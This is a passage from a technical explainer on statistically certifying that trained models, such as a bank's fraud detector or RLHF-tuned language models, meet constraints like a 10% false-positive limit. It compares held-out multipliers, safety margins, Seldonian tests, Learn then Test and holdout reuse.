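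They also tried only equal splits. Enforcing four constraints may not require half of Adult's data. If the multiplier player got a tenth instead, the fitting player would have 80% more examples. But the possible error in the held-out averages would rise from 3.2 to 7.1 points, according to the bound in their Theorem 1 with the settings from the fraud example. The best ratio probably depends on whether more data would help more with fitting the model or with enforcing the constraints.

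Developers often choose hyperparameters on held-out data and then retrain on all the data. They could do the same with multipliers, but Cotter and colleagues didn't test this. The multiplier that works for a model trained on half the data may be wrong for one trained on all of it, and the retrained model would have no held-out data left to check its constraints.

On the Adult dataset, training with the constraint but without splitting reduced the test violation from 0.075 to 0.011 and left the test error at 15.6%. A slightly stricter limit might have removed the remaining violation while losing less accuracy than the 1.3 points lost by splitting, but Cotter and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test large models, so we can't tell from their experiments how splitting works for networks with millions of parameters.

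### A stricter limit on all the data

Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, later made the missing comparison. They first proved that, when the sample is large, a model from ordinary constrained training violates the constraint in the population about half the time, because training puts the model exactly at the constraint's limit on the sample. The result assumes a smooth problem with a fixed number of parameters and a constraint that affects the solution.

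To meet the constraint with 95% probability, they add a safety margin:

sample violation + 1.64 × standard error ≤ 0

The standard error depends on the model, so a model whose results vary less gets a smaller margin. For the bank's 1,000 honest applicants, the margin means training to a limit of about 8.5%. Adding the margin directly makes the problem hard to optimise, so Xue and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold under every slight reweighting of the sample. With enough data, this has nearly the same effect.

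The experiments tested the method with logistic regression on the Adult dataset, using limits of 1 to 5 percentage points on the difference between the positive rates for men and women. The full dataset served as the population, so the true violation could be calculated exactly, and each of the 100 training samples was half its size. Ordinary constrained training met the limit about half the time. With the margin, the model met the limit about as often as intended, for target rates from 60% to 95%. At the 95% target, the error rate was about 2 percentage points higher than without a margin.

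The two-dataset approach met the limit only slightly more often than ordinary training, and its error varied more between samples. On records of credit card defaults, it again met the limit more often than ordinary training but had a higher error. It didn't reach the high success rates achieved with the margin.

These results are compatible with those of Cotter and colleagues, because Cotter and colleagues measured the average size of the violation, while Xue and colleagues counted how often one occurred. The two-dataset method leaves the model exactly at the constraint's limit on the held-out data, so the model will still slightly violate the constraint on the population in about half of all runs, even without a systematic gap. Logistic regression also overfits little, so splitting the data had little overfitting to correct. For a simple model, training on all the data with a margin on the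 constraint seems better than splitting.

This margin, like any stricter limit on the training data, doesn't help a network that fits those data perfectly. A developer could instead set the multipliers and add the margin on held-out data, but neither paper tested that combination.

A margin wouldn't easily solve the problem with the business listings either. For 19 independent constraints to all hold with 95% probability, each must hold with 99.7% probability, which takes a margin of about 2.8 standard errors. In a country with 50 true matches in the sample, only a model that finds all 50 would pass. Its estimated standard error would then be zero, so the margin would also be zero and offer no protection.

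### Later evidence

The census benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues reports results on both training and test data, but it doesn't compare one dataset with two. In the Oklahoma experiment, the constraint allowed the average losses for white and non-white people to differ by at most 0.005. Two algorithms based on the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual Lagrangian, met this limit on the training data. On the test data, the difference drifted slightly towards negative values, which can violate the limit because it applies in both directions.

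In the runs used to choose settings, these two algorithms had average held-out violations of 0.0070 and 0.0074, compared with 0.020 for ordinary training. The constraint therefore removed most of the held-out violation, but the remaining violation was still larger than the allowed difference.

The benchmark also measured departures from equalized odds, which the constraint didn't directly limit:

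| Method | Departure, training | Departure, test | Error, training | Error, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.124 | 0.155 | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Fairness penalty with fixed weight | 0.128 | 0.141 | 19.0% | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.112 | 0.114 | 21.0% | 24.4% |
| Augmented Lagrangian with smoothing | 0.091 | 0.108 | 20.8% | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.103 | 0.123 | 23.0% | 23.9% |
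| Switching subgradient | 0.139 | 0.168 | 19.1% | 21.2% |

Every method had a larger departure from the constraint on the test data than on the training data. Some of the increase is probably noise, because the test set is an eighth the size of the training set and small samples inflate measured disparities. The augmented Lagrangian without smoothing had the smallest increase in departure but the largest increase in error.

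Kliachkin and colleagues' algorithms accept a separate dataset for the constraints, but supplying held-out data there wouldn't reproduce the method of Cotter and colleagues. The algorithms also use the constraint data to calculate gradients for the model's parameters, so the model would start fitting the held-out examples.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to set multipliers on held-out data during training. The closest is *Learning Samples Importance* (2026), which concerns constraints on individual examples and trains a function to predict each example's multiplier. Its method can hold out some examples to check whether the predictions agree with multipliers from a separately trained reference, but it doesn't use those examples to set the multipliers.

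*Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a separate multiplier for each training example. It reports that the distribution of violations carries over to new data. Held-out examples couldn't be used to set these multipliers directly, because each multiplier belongs to a particular training example.

Other recent work updates the multipliers on the training data, as in the one-dataset baseline. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained language models to judge whether a document supports a claim. Their constraints require the model to give the same correct answer when someone rewords the text. Across 11 tasks, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.7% with adjustable multipliers and 77.3% with fixed ones. They set the tolerances to zero, so the measured violation is never negative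 and the multipliers can never decrease. They report no constraint values for training or test data, so the higher F1 scores don't show whether the models treat reworded text more consistently on new cases.

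## Using held-out data as a pass-or-fail test

Setting multipliers or cut-offs on held-out data moves a detector towards the 10% limit. To find out whether the finished detector meets the limit, the bank has to freeze it and measure it on data that had no influence on it. The bank should use the result only to decide whether to release the detector. If it changes the detector in response to the result, the bank can no longer use that data to test it.

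### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made this test part of the training algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the dataset, a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns, g is that model's violation in the population, and δ is the failure probability that the user accepts. Only D is random, so the probability describes the procedure and not a finished detector, which either complies or doesn't. If δ = 5% and the bank could repeat the whole process on many fresh datasets, at most about 5% of the runs would return a detector that violates the limit.

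Their algorithms work in three steps:

1. Split the data at random into D₁ and D₂. Their regression algorithms put 20% in D₁ and 80% in D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose a single candidate model.
3. Use D₂ to compute an upper bound on the candidate's violation that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The guarantee comes entirely from step 3. It holds however large the model is and however poorly step 2 worked, because D₂ had no part in choosing the candidate. If D₂ is reasonably large, a network that flags no honest applicants in D₁ but 13% of new ones will almost certainly fail the test.

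Returning "No Solution Found" counts as compliant because the bank can keep its existing system. An algorithm that always returns this result is therefore Seldonian, though useless. Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not be suitable if the bank has no existing system and has to make a decision anyway.

### Choosing a candidate that will pass

A candidate at exactly 10% would nearly always fail, so step 2 has to aim lower. It knows which test is coming and how many cases D₂ contains, but it can't see those cases. It therefore predicts the upper bound from D₁. In the version that uses Student's t-test, the two conditions are

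candidate selection: average violation on D₁ + 2 × t × s₁ / √n₂ ≤ 0

safety test: average violation on D₂ + t × s₂ / √n₂ ≤ 0

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two parts, n₂ is the number of cases in D₂, and t is about 1.645 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 makes the prediction deliberately pessimistic. Without it, the algorithm would often pick candidates that only just seem to pass, and then return nothing.

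Suppose the bank has 5,000 honest applicants, with 1,000 in D₁ and 4,000 in D₂. Candidate selection then accepts a detector that flags up to 8.5% of those in D₁, and the safety test passes one that flags up to 9.2% of those in D₂. A detector at the 8.5% limit in D₁ can therefore have a rate up to 0.7 percentage points higher in D₂ and still pass.

That is enough for a simple model but not for a network that fits D₁ perfectly, because such a network meets the limit on D₁ however it treats new applicants. The test still protects the bank but may leave it without a detector. The bank could improve its chances of getting one by splitting D₁ again and using the second piece to set the multipliers or the cut-off.

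The best way to split the data between D₁ and D₂ is unknown. *Safety Test*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial on these algorithms, puts 40% in D₁ and 60% in D₂ and calls the choice arbitrary.

Thomas and colleagues used their Seldonian algorithms to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the two groups' average errors within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence. In a second task, predicting whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, the researchers tested five definitions of fairness over 250 trials. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. Fairlearn and another fairness method each violated at least one, as expected, since neither leaves a margin for sampling error. With little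 data, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no model.

### How many cases a certificate needs

By Hoeffding's inequality, a detector passes at a 10% limit if

measured rate + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)) ≤ 0.10

where n is the number of honest applicants in the test. If the measured rate is 8%, the square root can be at most 0.02. For 95% confidence this gives

n ≥ log 20 / (2 × 0.02²) = 3,745

or about 3,750 honest applicants. As with training limits, the binomial distribution gives a looser pass mark. A detector with a true rate of exactly 10% still passes at most 5% of the time, but the bank needs only about 640 honest applicants.

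If the bank tests 100 candidates from a list fixed in advance, the union bound requires each to pass at 0.05% instead of 5%:

| Measured rate | One candidate, Hoeffding | One candidate, binomial | 100 candidates, Hoeffding | 100 candidates, binomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 600 | 120 | 1,520 | 360 |
| 8% | 3,750 | 640 | 9,500 | 2,350 |
| 9% | 15,000 | 2,500 | 38,000 | 9,600 |

The required sample size depends far more on the distance from the limit than on the number of candidates. Going from 8% to 9% roughly quadruples it, while going from one candidate to 100 multiplies it by 2.5 under Hoeffding's inequality and by less than 4 under the binomial test.

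The t-test appears to need even less data, about 500 applicants at a measured rate of 8%, but it assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, which is only roughly true for a rate near 10%. With 502 applicants, a detector just over the limit passes about 7% of the time instead of 5%. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian" and recommend them where exact bounds would need an impractical amount of data, as long as developers state the assumptions.

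All these sample sizes are based on the *measured* rate. If a detector's true rate is 8%, its measured rate will be above 8% about half the time, so with 640 applicants it has only an even chance of passing. For a 90% chance, the bank needs roughly 1,800 applicants with the binomial test or 6,200 with Hoeffding's inequality.

### Several constraints at once

Suppose the limit applies separately in ten regions. The bank doesn't need a stricter test in each region, because the detector has to pass all ten tests. A detector that violates the limit in some region is accepted only if it passes that region's test by luck, which has a probability of at most 5%.

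Requiring a detector to pass every region's test makes it more likely that a good detector will be rejected. With 1,000 honest applicants per region, a detector with a true rate of 8% in every region has a 70% chance of passing each test but only about a 3% chance of passing all ten. With 4,000 per region, the chance of passing all ten is about 97%.

### Testing again after a failure

Developers naturally want to fix a model that fails and test it again. Even if the bank draws new test data each time, a detector that violates the constraint has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, so the chance of at least one wrong pass in 20 such attempts is 64%. Reusing the same data adds another problem. Suppose a developer looks at the honest applicants whom the failed detector flagged, notices that many applied at night, and removes the hour from the model. The revised detector may do better on those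 applicants without doing better on others.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large this effect can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 features of pure noise and a random label, so no classifier could have an expected accuracy above 50% on fresh data. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign in each. The analyst then built a classifier in which the 500 of these features with the strongest training correlations voted on the label. It was over 63% accurate on the held-out set but 50% accurate on fresh data. The analyst had not fitted parameters to the held-out set in the usual sense, but had used it both to confirm features and to measure the result.

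Ng's *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data* (1997) considers a developer who picks the model with the lowest error on held-out data. With many models and noisy data, the lowest error is likely to be partly due to luck, and Ng showed that a model with a somewhat higher held-out error can be the better choice. In one set of experiments, his method for finding such a model consistently beat picking the one with the lowest error. The method improves the choice of model, but it doesn't certify the model chosen.

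### Limiting what a failure reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed two ways of reusing held-out data safely. In one, Thresholdout, analysts access the held-out set only through an algorithm. The analyst asks for an average, such as a detector's false positive rate, and the algorithm computes it on both the training and held-out sets. If the two values are close, it returns the training value. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

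Thresholdout is less convenient for certification. In the simulation, its answers could be off by about 4 points, too much for a bank that needs to distinguish 8% from 10%. The theorem behind it also requires about 345 million held-out cases for 100 questions, a budget of ten, an error of 2 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their experiment used much weaker settings. A network that fits its training data perfectly would also use up the budget quickly, since its training and held-out rates are always far apart.

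The other method, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions. The proof works by counting the possible sequences of answers. If everything the developer learns from the held-out set fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ sequences, and a union bound over all of them gives a guarantee that holds for whichever one occurs.

The same counting works for a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the bank stops at the first pass and the developer learns only that each earlier detector failed. Every result before the first pass is a failure, so the second detector is the one the developer would build after one failure, the third is the one after two, and so on. As in the proof for multipliers, these detectors form a fixed list that the held-out data can't change. The bank must set the maximum number of attempts beforehand. With a maximum of 100, it needs the same 9,500 honest applicants as for 100 candidates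 fixed in advance.

Telling the developer even slightly more than pass or fail can greatly increase the amount of held-out data needed. Suppose the bank allows ten attempts in its ten regions, and measured rates are 8%. If the developer learns only that a detector failed, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 6,600 honest applicants per region. If the developer also learns which regions failed, each failure can involve any of 1,023 combinations of regions, and the requirement rises to about 82,000. This figure covers the worst case. Most developers would overfit to the held-out data less than that, but measuring how much less requires fresh data.

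### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes how to choose a model's settings using a series of statistical tests. The developer trains a model, lists possible settings, such as cut-offs, and uses held-out data to test whether the model exceeds the limit at each one. With 95% confidence, all the settings that pass meet the limit, so the developer can pick the most accurate of them, even using the same data to compare them. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing.

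Their test also works for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, where the plain binomial calculation doesn't apply. In the 8% example, it needs about 1,000 cases, compared with 3,750 for the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality.

The method can test every setting at the stricter level that the union bound requires, or it can use fixed-sequence testing, which needs less data. Suppose the bank has trained 100 detectors with multipliers ranging from very low to very high. It tests them in order from the highest multiplier to the lowest, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. A violating detector can pass only if the first violating detector in the sequence passes its own test, which has a probability of at most 5%. This limit holds for any number of detectors, so at a measured rate of 8% the bank needs 640 honest applicants instead of 2,350.

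In fixed-sequence testing, the bank continues after a pass and stops at the first failure. A developer who revises a model until it passes does the reverse, continuing after each failure and getting another chance to pass by luck. The bank must choose the order without looking at the test data. A poor order doesn't invalidate the result, but testing may stop before it reaches the better detectors.

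### A third set for certification

Some methods use the same held-out data to adjust a classifier and to certify that it meets the constraint. The umbrella algorithm and Learn then Test do this by accounting for the search over cut-offs. The practical algorithm for setting multipliers has no such guarantee for neural networks, and neither does a cut-off chosen to flag exactly 10% of held-out applicants. In those cases, the bank needs a third set of data that wasn't used to set the parameters, multipliers or cut-offs.

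If the bank keeps 2,000 honest applicants for this, the binomial test allows 177 flags. The chance of passing depends on the detector's true rate:

| True false positive rate | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 8% | 92% |
| 9% | 43% |
| 10% | just under 5% |

A bank that sets its multipliers to reach exactly 10% on held-out data will therefore usually fail certification, so it needs to aim for about 8%. A pass also applies only to the detector the bank tested, not to one it later retrains on all three sets.

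*SNPL* (2025) describes a way to avoid the split. The method learns a rule for choosing actions and evaluates it on the entire dataset, relying on algorithmic stability, meaning that changing one record hardly affects the result. On data about personalised text messages, the method improved detection rates by up to 300%. The largest gains came when there were many possible rules and the data were noisy.

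### An application to language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian method to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high predicted reward. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, adds a cost model that learns which responses people consider more harmful. Safe RLHF maximises reward while requiring the average cost to be at most zero, and enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

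The new method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into one part for training and one for a safety test. During training it uses a stricter constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ

where τ is the limit. K is the sum of two terms. One allows for the noise in each small training batch, and the other anticipates the safety test, with the same factor of 2 that Thomas and colleagues use. After training, a t-test on the prompts set aside decides whether to return the model.

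Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest one, with 1,000 resampled training examples and an accepted failure rate of 10%. All 30 models passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. Zero failures in 30 independent runs is just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. Because the test rejected no models, the experiment shows that the stricter training worked but provides little evidence about whether the test catches bad models.

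In another experiment, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B on 72,000 examples, kept 4,000 for the safety test, and lowered the limit in steps:

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | violated | violated |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Each setting was run only once. The stricter constraint didn't make the model less helpful. GPT-4 compared HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30, with the rest tied. It rated HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

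The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which may differ from people's judgments of harm. The limit of zero is also somewhat arbitrary. The cost model learns only from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score wouldn't change how well the model fits the comparisons, but it would move many responses across the limit. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

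### Guarantees that hold on average

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that gives up less performance. It limits the expected loss, averaged over both new cases and the random draw of the calibration data, which is the held-out data used to set the method's controls.

The two guarantees lead to different cut-offs. For an average guarantee, the bank adds one imaginary honest applicant and assumes the detector flags that person. With 400 held-out applicants, it can allow 39 flags, since 40/401 is just under 10%. The umbrella algorithm, with its 95% guarantee, allows only 29. With 39 flags, the true rate exceeds 10% for nearly half of all possible held-out sets, but lower rates from the other sets keep the average within the limit. The average guarantee may suit a company that calibrates hundreds of detectors and cares about the total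 number of false alarms. A bank with one detector and a legal limit probably wants the high-confidence version, although that version doesn't limit how high the rate can go in the remaining 5% of cases.

Prinster and colleagues extend this idea to systems that choose actions. They start with a safe policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy optimised for performance. They limit how much more likely the new policy can be to choose any action than the safe policy is. They try progressively looser limits, estimate the risk of each from the safe policy's data, and stop before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance.

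In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecular design problem. Over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible without control, but the share stayed near the chosen tolerance with control. Fairly loose tolerances, above 60%, led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. On medical questions, a related method from the same paper filtered out false claims and kept more of the true ones than Learn then Test, which Prinster and colleagues attribute to Learn then Test's stronger guarantee. Under their theorems, the expected loss can exceed the tolerance by a term that depends on how much one calibration example can change the result. The policy-control method also uses approximate weights, although its theorem assumes exact ones.

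### What a pass leaves open

A 95% guarantee means that the procedure returns a violating detector in at most 5% of all runs, but the share of violators among the detectors that pass can be much higher. Suppose 100 banks each test one detector on 2,000 honest applicants. Ten detectors have a true rate of 8%, and 90 are just above the 10% limit. About nine of the compliant detectors pass, and so do four or five of the violating ones, so about a third of the certified detectors violate the limit. The guarantee still holds, because fewer than 5% of the 100 runs returned a violating detector. How far to trust a pass therefore depends partly on how good the candidates usually are.

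A pass also applies only to the population that supplied the test data. In the earlier example, if students grow to a fifth of the bank's honest applicants, a certified detector that flags 25% of students and 8% of the others will flag 11.4% of honest applicants overall. The problem is harder for language models because, as Chittepu and colleagues note, people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. The guarantee Chittepu and colleagues give assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same. Prinster and colleagues say their method may also need recalibration if the mix of inputs shifts, and they point to statistical monitoring as a way to detect this.

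A pass also doesn't protect groups that nobody specified. A detector can flag 8% of honest applicants overall while flagging 30% of those in a group that makes up 5% of them, as long as it flags about 6.8% of everyone else. A test set of 3,750 honest applicants would include nearly 190 members of that group, more than enough to reveal the problem if the bank had recorded group membership and checked the group's rate. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.
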